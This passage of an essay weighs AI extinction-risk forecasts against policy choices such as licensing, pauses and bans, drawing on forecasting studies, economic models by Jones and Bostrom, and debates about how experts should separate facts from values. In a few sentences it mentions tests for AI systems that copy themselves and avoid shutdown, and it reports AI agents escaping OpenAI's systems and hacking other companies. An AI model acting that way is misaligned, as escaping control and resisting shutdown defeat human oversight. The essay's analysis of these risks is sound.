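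This causes trouble when a parliament uses the forecast to decide on the rules. Suppose again that the chance of extinction is 10% without licensing and 5% with it, and that the forecaster thinks parliament is 80% likely to pass the law. If a journalist simply asks for the chance of extinction, the honest answer is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%

Ada, who earlier put the cost of licensing at 2%, reads this as the risk without the law, so she thinks licensing would cut the risk only from 6% to 5%. By the earlier formula, that would justify a cost of at most 1.1%, so she votes against the law. But the forecast was low because the forecaster expected members like Ada to vote for it. A second forecaster, who agrees about the technology but gives the law only a 20% chance of passing, puts the risk at 9%. The two appear to disagree about AI because they disagree about whether parliament will pass the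 law.

A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) illustrates this with asteroids. If we were certain to deflect any large asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect the asteroids.

The solution is to give one forecast for each policy: 10% if parliament rejects the law and 5% if it passes it. Neither figure depends on how anyone expects the vote to go. But the word "if" needs care, because governments may pass such laws *when* they are frightened. In this invented example, a serious AI accident may or may not happen first:

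| | Chance | Chance that governments then license | Extinction risk with licensing | Extinction risk without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | 50% | 90% | 8% | 16% |
| No serious accident | 50% | 10% | 2% | 4% |

Licensing halves the risk in both rows. But in 90% of the futures with licensing, an accident has revealed a dangerous technology, so the average risk across all the futures with licensing is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 2% = 7.4%. Across the futures without licensing, it is 0.1 × 16% + 0.9 × 4% = 5.2%. Someone who compared these two figures would conclude that licensing makes extinction more likely. Parliament needs to know what the law itself would change, so it should give the two rows equal weight in both columns, which yields 5% with licensing and 10% without.

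Greaves runs into the same problem when she defines existential catastrophe. Discovering that a dictatorship was permanent would be terrible news about the future but would not itself make the future worse. She therefore prefers to calculate probabilities based on what an event causes rather than what it is evidence for.

The reader who raised the asteroid example doubts that this can work for AI, because there is no clear "no policy" case for comparison. Companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, since customers want products that follow instructions. This makes it hard to estimate the risk with no precautions at all. Parliament has an easier question, because it only needs to compare the law with what companies and other governments would do without it.

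Published forecasts rarely compare the risk with and without a policy such as licensing. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked experts how the risk depends on the rate of AI progress. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe, as the institute defined it, by 2100 if progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. These forecasts help a government judge how urgent the problem is, but they don't show how licensing would change the risk.

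### Whether values explain the disagreement

Even when forecasters answer the same question, their numbers can differ by a factor of hundreds. If the difference came from their values, policymakers could not treat the numbers as empirical claims. To find out where it comes from, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023 for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried participants were experts suggested by the project's funder and people in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. For eight weeks, both groups read, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

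The project defined existential catastrophe so that people could check whether one had occurred, whatever their values. Either humanity goes extinct, or, for at least a million years, the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. The drawback is that the definition excludes a rich and populous world under the permanent control of AI.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The discussions contributed little to even that small change. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the danger. This is another case of expected policy affecting a forecast.

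Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The groups also mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming. Both medians were close to 90% for AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals once humans arrived.

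Nothing that could happen by 2030 seemed very likely to settle the disagreement. One of the best tests they found was whether evaluators would discover AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The choice of endpoint had a far larger effect. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and added outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. A writer can therefore make informed people look deeply divided by quoting the figures for 2100, or broadly in agreement by quoting those for a thousand years.

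All of these are disagreements about what will happen, and at least one sceptic thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. But Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure anyone's moral or political views, and they leave open whether motives other than the search for truth played a part. People who distrust long chains of theoretical argument, as the sceptics tended to, may have learned that distrust from experience or may simply dislike the conclusions.

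A later survey measures preferences more directly. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their opinions formed two clusters. Experts in one saw AI as a controllable tool, and those in the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Participants who wanted advanced AI "soon" tended to agree that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, while those who never wanted it built averaged 1.8.

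We would see this pattern if hopes influenced beliefs, but also if everyone were perfectly rational, because a person who thinks the off switch will work has good reason to want AI sooner. Knowledge may matter too, since the least worried experts knew least about the main ideas in AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, so the clusters may look different among experts at large. Separating the explanations would require following the same people over time to see whether their forecasts respond to unwelcome evidence.

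The contrast between worried experts and calm superforecasters may also be out of date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026. In the survey on major risks that followed, superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about an outcome far milder than extinction. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%.

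### Are the numbers fit for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, object to using these estimates in policy at all. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is to use a model, as astronomers do when they combine a physical model with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones, but nobody has such a model of technology and politics. The third is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". The economist Tim Harford makes the same complaint in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), where he describes the practice as making up a number.

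In a 2022 tournament, forecasters tried for months to persuade one another. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't show whom to trust, because rare events hardly affect anyone's score. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. An observer would have to score about a hundred million forecasts by one common method, or a trillion by another, to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster come out ahead. So a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could have an excellent record for life.

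That argument works well against estimates around 1%, but less well against the 10% or 25% that worries people most. A forecaster who kept giving 10% to things that almost never happen would have a visibly poor record after fifty forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor can still answer that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI. Forecasting records have not settled the matter so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 of the tournament's questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it is not yet known whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on existential risk.

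Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used several sets of comparable events to work out a starting estimate, and got a much higher probability for AI gaining control over the world than for human extinction. He admits that this took many subjective judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that this proves their point, though they accept that choosing comparable events always takes some judgement, even for car insurance. The two cases differ only in how much judgement they need, so Narayanan and Kapoor have to say how much is too much.

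Their answer to that question rests on the value judgment that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore examine at length why forecasters might overestimate the risk, and set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate it, because in their view those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. This political principle is respectable, but it also gives a value what Douglas calls an indirect role, since the harm of a needless restriction determines how much evidence an estimate requires. Someone who thought extinction far worse than a needless licensing requirement could demand evidence of safety instead.

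A government that ignores the estimates still relies on a probability. Voting against licensing makes sense for Ada only if she thinks the law would cut the risk of extinction by less than about two percentage points. She may have no better grounds for that belief than the forecaster has for 10%. Another reader of the essay makes a similar objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, the reader asks, how can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it?

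They recommend policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates" and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader suggests that the policies should also do good if the risk is high. Some measures, such as better security against theft at AI companies, might pass both tests. Licensing might save everyone if the danger is real, but it probably fails the first test because it would slow research without any benefit if the danger is imaginary.

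## From an extinction probability to a policy

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on the social network X. He had spent three years training AI models, mostly at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreed with him and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

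Hubinger had more or less asserted the first half of the licensing sentence, and many people wanted the second half. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon proposed no new laws, named no project that anyone could shut down, and produced no documents to show that either company had ignored warning signs. Only the lack of documents weakens a factual claim, since someone can report a fire without knowing how to put it out. Weber might even have praised a researcher for stopping at the facts.

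Coxon went further, though. "Responsibly" and "gambling" both describe and evaluate. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he also tentatively suggested a policy, writing that the solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

Others drew their own conclusions from the same warning. Fortune (2026) reported that the US senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and planned a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but his own plan was to slow down without halting training. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions a third proposal, a July petition in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help "deliberately pace" development. Paddo concludes that Amodei and Coxon never disagreed about the danger, only about who should be in control.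 This doesn't follow, because they may also disagree about whether a ban would work.

Public statements also differ in how far they go from describing a danger to recommending a policy. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Calling something a priority is a value judgement, but the statement recommends no particular action. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, and their companies continued to build more powerful AI.

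In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last at least until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Someone who takes the danger seriously but thinks a ban would be unenforceable could sign the 2023 statement and refuse to sign this one. Neither statement includes a probability, so someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% could each sign both.

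### Four missing premises

To get from Hubinger's estimate to "so governments should license the training of advanced AI", someone has to supply at least four premises:

| Premise | Kind | Questions it raises |
|---|---|---|
| How far licensing lowers the risk | Factual | Would companies comply? Would foreign rivals catch up? Would anyone use the extra time to make AI safer? |
| What licensing costs | Mixed | How much growth and medical progress would it delay? How bad is it for officials to gain power over companies? |
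| How to weigh the outcomes | Evaluative | How much worse is extinction than slower growth? Do people who don't exist yet count? |
| Who may impose it | Mixed | Who has the legal power and the means to enforce it? Whose consent do they need? |

Someone can accept the other three premises and still reject the last one. Coxon's complaint was partly of this kind, since he thought private companies should not make such decisions alone. People who accept all four may still prefer another policy that achieves the same result with fewer drawbacks.

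Public arguments often leave it unclear which premise is in dispute. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support a ban, and that the government said this was not the right approach. This answer could mean that a ban would fail, that it would cost too much, or that Britain should not act alone.

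### How much time a delay buys

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training run for its next model by six weeks, which gave forecasters a chance to test the factual premise. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. On that estimate, assuming that a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by six weeks would overstate the effect by a factor of 14 to 21.

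The group also modelled waiting periods, during which a company may not use a newly trained model to help develop better ones. Anthropic is trying a period of 14 days, and Amodei has suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. The medians assume that the rule stays in force while AI increasingly speeds up its own development:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
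|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

Supporters and opponents of a slowdown can both use these figures, because they don't depend on whether a delay is good. But the figures measure time rather than risk. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from progress in making AI safe. A delay lowers the risk of extinction only if someone uses it to make AI safer or to prepare for the danger.

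People disagree about how much time it would take to reduce the risk. Lifland's group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, the group expects this to require an international agreement. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate a deal, and resume slowly if China seemed determined to race regardless. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

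The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's measures are far too weak. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says that a 14-day wait is like slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop. This comparison contains the factual claim that driving a little slower hardly reduces the chance of a fall. If slowing down a little made the driver noticeably safer, Häggström could still call 85 too fast, but he would have less reason to call the change almost worthless.

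### Trading growth against extinction

Even an exact figure for how far a policy lowers the risk wouldn't settle whether to adopt it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) works out how much the decision depends on how people weigh the outcomes. In his simplest model, people choose how many years, T, to use AI before stopping. AI raises economic growth to g = 10% a year, but each year of use carries a chance δ of human extinction. After T years, each person's consumption is e^(gT) times what it was, and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

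Jones measures the value of a year of life, v, in years of consumption. In the United States a typical figure is $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption of $40,000, so v starts at 6. Another year of AI brings growth of g and an expected loss of δ × v. It is worth having as long as

v < g / δ

As people get richer, v rises, because their lives become better and an extra dollar matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, even infinite consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is for the average American today.

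With a yearly risk of 1%, g / δ is 10, so people should use AI until v rises from 6 to 10. Under log utility, v is 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown, so consumption has to grow about 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%. With γ at 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%, which takes four and a half years.

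| γ | Years of AI use at 1% yearly risk | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk accepted | At 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% | Stop at once |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | Stop at once |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | Stop at once |

At a yearly risk of 1%, two planners who agree on every fact can therefore recommend very different policies because one gives more weight to wealth. At 2%, g / δ is 5, which is below 6, and both planners stop immediately. So a small change in the facts can reverse a policy, just as a difference in values can. The turning point is a yearly risk of about 1.7%, and nobody can currently estimate the risk precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that level.

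Jones says that the figures of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". He uses the model to show what the answer depends on, not to decide whether to shut down AI. The starting value of 6 for v summarises how people trade money against small risks of death, which is a matter of fact, but applying it to extinction is a value judgement. If v started at 4 instead, the planner with log utility would accept a yearly risk of 2% for ten years, or 18% in total. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and Jones acknowledges that many people see these very differently.

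In another version of the model, AI brings a single, immediate risk of extinction. If γ is 2 and AI only speeds up growth, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%. In this model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra wealth does as people get richer.

### If only people alive today count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes longer life the main benefit. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence might cure ageing, so that people of every age died at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. They could then expect to live another 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Compared with never launching it, launching now raises life expectancy if

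(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. A 90% chance of extinction would still leave an average of 140 years. But the limit depends heavily on how much the promised medicine extends life. If superintelligence extended the average from 40 years to only 60, the highest tolerable risk would be 33%.

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by one percentage point, but about one person in 40 dies that year and loses the chance of a much longer life. By Bostrom's formula, waiting isn't worth it. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year removes five points, and by the formula, it's best to wait about nine years, until the risk has fallen to around 19%.

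Bostrom counts only the interests of existing people and leaves those of future generations for later work. He says his analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations", because nobody can simply choose a launch date, and a badly designed pause might drive research underground, hand it to the military or turn into a permanent ban. If pressed for a practical conclusion, he would move quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pause briefly before using it widely.

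He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A passenger who refuses to fly is safe, but a patient who refuses the surgery dies. Each person now alive is like the patient, because we will all die of something. Humanity as a whole may be more like the passenger, because it could survive for a very long time without superintelligence.

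In *Full speed ahead!*, an essay criticising both Bostrom and Amodei, Häggström says that Bostrom cannot escape responsibility by calling his results mere calculations. Bostrom chose to publish the case that counts only existing people and to postpone the other case, which may come too late to matter. Häggström does not dispute the algebra here. The choice of whose life-years to count can favour a policy without any false statement, as can the choice between measuring deaths per ton of coal and deaths per miner.

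Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what existing people want. He expects that the average person would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence. If someone considers the longer life k times as good as the one they expect now, they should accept any risk below 1 − 1/k. Refusing a 1% risk means k is at most about 1.01, so the extra centuries would be worth almost nothing to them. Some people may feel that way, but it seems more likely that those who refuse care about something the formula omits, such as their grandchildren or the survival of humanity. Bostrom allows that people care about one another, but he considers only people who are already alive and thinks the effects roughly cancel out.

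Häggström's strongest objection is about consent, which Bostrom doesn't discuss. Surgeons need a patient's permission even when an operation is clearly in the patient's interest. Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. His objection concerns who may impose a policy, which we can't determine from any value of x. The objection also applies to a ban, since people with fatal diseases could complain that others had denied them a possible cure without asking.

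A vote would not remove the conflict of interest. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young and comfortable. In Jeffrey's vaccine example, the physician and the vet could each apply their own threshold to the same batch, but the old and the young can't do the same with superintelligence, because a single launch would affect them both.

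### Counting people who do not exist yet

Future generations can change the answer completely. Suppose that without superintelligence the population would stay at its present size for another 100,000 years. That comes to 100,000 years of life for each person now alive, instead of 40. Suppose also that superintelligence would give everyone alive today another 1,360 years and make no difference to anyone born later. Launching it then increases the total only if

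(1 − x) × 101,360 > 100,000

The highest tolerable risk falls from 97% to about 1.3%, although no forecast about AI has changed. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss when people never come to exist, so someone could reject this calculation without making a factual mistake.

Giving future people more weight doesn't always favour caution, however, because superintelligence might improve their lives too. Jones tests this in a version of his model where AI brings unlimited wealth and γ is 2. Giving the future more weight lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI has no effect on death rates, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI also halves death rates, because every later generation benefits from longer lives.

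The case for caution is stronger when waiting is an option. Ten years is one ten-thousandth of 100,000 years, so a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.01 percentage points, provided that humanity could still launch superintelligence afterwards and the wait brought no comparable dangers. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best from this perspective if they make extinction less likely, and he repeats the point in a note to the new paper. His earlier view and his new calculation are consistent because they count different people.

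### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of a ban, rely much less on future generations. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and so cannot choose what goals the systems will have. They expect a superintelligence to pursue goals incompatible with human survival, and they think humanity would not get a second attempt. They want countries to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms.

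If the two advocates are right about the danger, Bostrom's inequality supports them. With x at 99%, launching superintelligence now would leave people an average of 14 years to live instead of 40. In his timing model, never launching is even the best choice if the risk starts extremely high and research hardly reduces it. So he and the advocates disagree about whether to launch now mainly because they disagree about x. People who put the risk at 10% can also support a ban, but they need another premise, such as that future generations count or that nobody has agreed to take the risk.

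*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026; So8res is Soares), a post published a year after the book of the same title, recalled that AI agents had escaped from OpenAI's systems that summer and hacked other companies. This is good evidence that developers can lose control of their systems. It is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone, because that also depends on what such a system would want and whether people could stop it.

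A high estimate of x also doesn't show that a ban would work. If only some countries joined, the others could keep developing AI, secretly or openly. Bostrom worries that a system strong enough to enforce a ban everywhere might permanently block AI or become a step towards global totalitarianism. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that even a serious risk of tyranny is better than near-certain extinction. Someone with a lower estimate has more reason to worry about tyranny, so the probability affects which side effects seem tolerable. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares appear to want superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay.

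### How much evidence regulation needs

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Waiting makes sense if it would produce evidence worth the delay. In 2025 two groups of AI researchers published different views on how much evidence governments should have before regulating.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, want policy to be based on scientific understanding rather than hype. They also want policy to produce more evidence, such as by encouraging companies to test models before release and by protecting outside researchers who look for flaws. Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is indispensable but warn that too high a standard leads governments to neglect some risks.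 They cite tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for more evidence helped industries delay regulation. They add that the available evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and because researchers can study familiar harms more easily than unprecedented ones. Human extinction would be an unprecedented harm, so it is among the risks that are harder to study.

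The two groups differ mostly in which mistake worries them more. Casper and colleagues also want regulation to begin by producing evidence. Their 15 goals for it include a register of AI models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection might have made it easier for Coxon to supply the documents his critics asked for. Under the threshold formula for inductive risk, governments need less evidence for these measures than for a ban, because an unnecessary reporting rule does much less harm than an unnecessary ban.

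Better evidence can even lead people with different values to the same policy. Ada and Ben, the two members of parliament, disagreed about whether to license AI when licensing would cut the risk from 10% to 5%. Suppose that the 10% is an average of two possibilities, and that new reporting rules would reveal which is true:

| What the evidence shows | Chance | Risk without licensing | Risk with licensing | Ada's vote | Ben's vote |
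|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very dangerous | 25% | 34% | 17% | For | For |
| AI is fairly safe | 75% | 2% | 1% | Against | Against |

With the evidence, Ada and Ben agree in both cases, although Ben still puts the cost of licensing at five times Ada's estimate. The example assumes that the evidence is clear and arrives in time. That is optimistic, because Rosenberg and colleagues' forecasters expected one of their best tests to settle little.

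Waiting for the evidence may also be dangerous. Without the evidence, Ben would vote against licensing and Ada would license at once. Ben therefore loses nothing by waiting, but given Ada's utilities, she should wait only if the delay adds less than about 0.8 percentage points to the chance of extinction.

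## What a workable separation looks like

Ada and Ben could both use the forecaster's figures because each figure belonged to a stated policy and left out what licensing would cost. Real advice is rarely that tidy. Several proposals try to bring it closer, and they differ mainly in what experts should do with the value judgements they cannot avoid. Applied to licensing, they would ask for roughly this:

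| Proposal | What experts would give parliament | Who supplies the values |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment apart from management | An estimate of the risk, made under written rules for doubtful cases | Officials, who approve the rules and choose the policy |
| Conditional advice | "If this is your aim, license", with other packages for other aims | Whoever picks a package |
| A map of policies | The effects and side effects of several policies | Politicians and the public, who may change their aims after reading it |
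| Democratic values | A headline result that follows the public's values wherever the evidence leaves a choice | The public, through surveys or organised discussion |
| Disclosure | Their own conclusion and the values behind it | The experts |

### Assessment and management

In 1983 the US National Research Council recommended that government agencies keep a clear distinction between risk assessment and risk management. Assessors find out whether a substance can do harm, how the harm grows with the dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and what this implies for their health. Managers then decide what to do, considering costs, the law and politics. According to Hicks (2023), in *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal*, this arrangement is politically appealing because experts could have authority over the facts and elected politicians over the decisions, without the two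 coming into conflict.

The council did not want to put the two jobs in separate organisations. It recognised that assessors have to make choices the evidence doesn't settle, such as which dose-response model to use, and it wanted agencies to write guidelines for those choices in advance. In the dioxin study, a guideline could have specified how all the pathologists should classify doubtful slides. Whoever wrote it would still have had to weigh missed tumours against false alarms, but would have done so once, in public, before anyone knew which company would benefit.

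In 1996 another report from the council revised this approach, recommending that analysis and discussion alternate from the start, with the people affected by a decision helping to define the problem and choose which harms to study. If they are involved only after the assessment is finished, the assessors may have answered a question that nobody was asking. Alternating gives up much of the separation in time, but people can decide together which harms to count and still rely on evidence to count them.

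### Advice that begins with "if"

Experts can also keep values separate by stating them as premises. The key distinction in *What Does Good Science‑Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* (Carrier 2021) is between promoting a value and presupposing it. Like Weber's adviser, a scientist can say which measures would serve an aim without endorsing that aim, or can take the aim from a government that commissioned the work.

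Carrier gives an example of advice that leaves values out altogether. In 2001 Germany's Radiation Protection Commission considered whether long-term mobile phone use was dangerous. It refused to recommend lower radiation limits as a precaution, because choosing a level of protection was a political decision. Carrier thinks such restraint makes advice politically useless. The commission could have said that *if* the government wanted to guard against harms that nobody had yet demonstrated, it should lower the limit, and otherwise leave it alone.

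Value judgments are harder to state when they look like facts. Economists who study climate policy use a discount rate to convert future losses into present ones. In 2006 and 2007, Nicholas Stern used 1.4% a year and William Nordhaus used 6%. Preventing $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth about $249 today at Stern's rate and about $3 at Nordhaus's. According to Carrier, Nordhaus took his rate from the interest rates of the time, which made it seem factual, but the choice also determines how much present generations owe to later ones. Nordhaus later let users of his model change the rate.

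A single conditional recommendation can still favour one side, so Carrier wants advisers to prepare several policy packages. For a new virus, one might prioritise public health, another the economy and a third individual liberty. Each should have consistent aims, reliable facts and feasible measures, and should account for side effects. Democratic bodies would then choose among the packages.

Experts can't write a package for every combination of small choices in a study, so Carrier proposes that they state the general principle behind those choices, such as "we preferred to overestimate harm". This works if the experts applied the principle consistently and noticed when they were applying it.

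### Aims that change along the way

Conditional advice assumes that people know what they want before they learn what it involves. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, argue that learning about the means often changes the aims. Their hypothetical example is a government that wants to limit global warming to 2°C as cheaply as possible. The cheapest route might rely heavily on fuel from crops. Growing those crops could raise food prices, and clearing land for them could release more greenhouse gases. The government would then have to add affordable food to its aims, and might even reconsider the 2°C target.

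Edenhofer and Kowarsch want experts to act as mapmakers, working with the people affected to work out the consequences of several policies. Politicians choose among the policies after a public debate, and researchers later check what happened. Edenhofer and Kowarsch say this model already guides part of the work of the IPCC, which, like the International AI Safety Report, is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. They follow Putnam in holding that facts are never free of values, while Carrier defends most of the value-free ideal. But Carrier notes that under both approaches experts should offer several policies, so advisers can adopt this practice without first settling the philosophical dispute.

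A map can reveal agreement that a yes-or-no question hides. Suppose that compulsory safety audits would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, and that Ada and Ben both give survival with audits a utility of 99.5:

| Policy | Risk of extinction | Expected utility for Ada | Expected utility for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | 10% | 90 | 90 |
| Audits | 9% | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| Licensing | 5% | 93.1 | 85.5 |

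If the adviser mentions only licensing, Ada votes for it and Ben votes against it. If the adviser also mentions audits, both prefer some new law to none, although they still disagree about which is best.

The same table shows how much power the adviser has. An adviser who left out the middle row would say nothing false, but the country could end up with no law at all. Edenhofer and Kowarsch acknowledge the danger, quoting the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that defining the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power". They propose involving politicians and other interested people in the selection and covering the main rival views, but somebody has to choose those people too. Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, points out that scientists routinely propose policies and comment on which ones would work, so philosophers who worry only about how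 scientists reach their probabilities overlook much of scientists' influence. Letting each side of a dispute add a policy to the list would at least make it harder to leave out an obvious compromise.

### Whose values go into the headline

Most people will read one figure rather than a map of the results under different assumptions. Schroeder's *Democratic Values* shows how much that figure can depend on value judgments. The Global Burden of Disease Study, first released in the 1990s, aimed to separate the measurement of ill health from advocacy. One of its most prominent findings was that psychiatric conditions caused 10.5% of the world's disease burden. The researchers had given less weight to losses further in the future and more to losses in the middle years of life. Without those two choices, the figure fell to 5.6%.

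The researchers had openly acknowledged that both choices were value judgements. Schroeder argues that such openness helps readers only if they can work out how the values affected the result. For example, learning that an adviser has a conflict of interest usually makes people trust the advice less, unless they can correct for it. Some choices are easy to reverse. If a survey counts an unwanted kiss as sexual assault and reports the number of such cases, a reader who disagrees can subtract them. But Schroeder found more than ten value choices in the disease study, and hardly anybody could work out how they interact.

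This suggests that experts should disclose particular choices, such as how they classified doubtful slides, rather than their general outlook, because readers can't use a statement like "We care about public health" to work out how many tumours to subtract.

Schroeder proposes that scientists use the public's values for their main result and add separate analyses based on other values. They could find out what the public values through surveys or citizens' panels, then remove values that are politically illegitimate, such as racist ones, and correct those that rest on factual mistakes. An environmentalist and an industrialist who followed the rule competently should reach roughly the same main result, so a difference between them would suggest an error.

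A study based on the public's values would be less useful to people with unusual values. Schroeder imagines Sally, who is far more cautious about her health than most people. If such a study finds a pesticide safe, she should accept that the government may permit it, but she has little reason to use it in her own garden and would need the separate analysis to decide.

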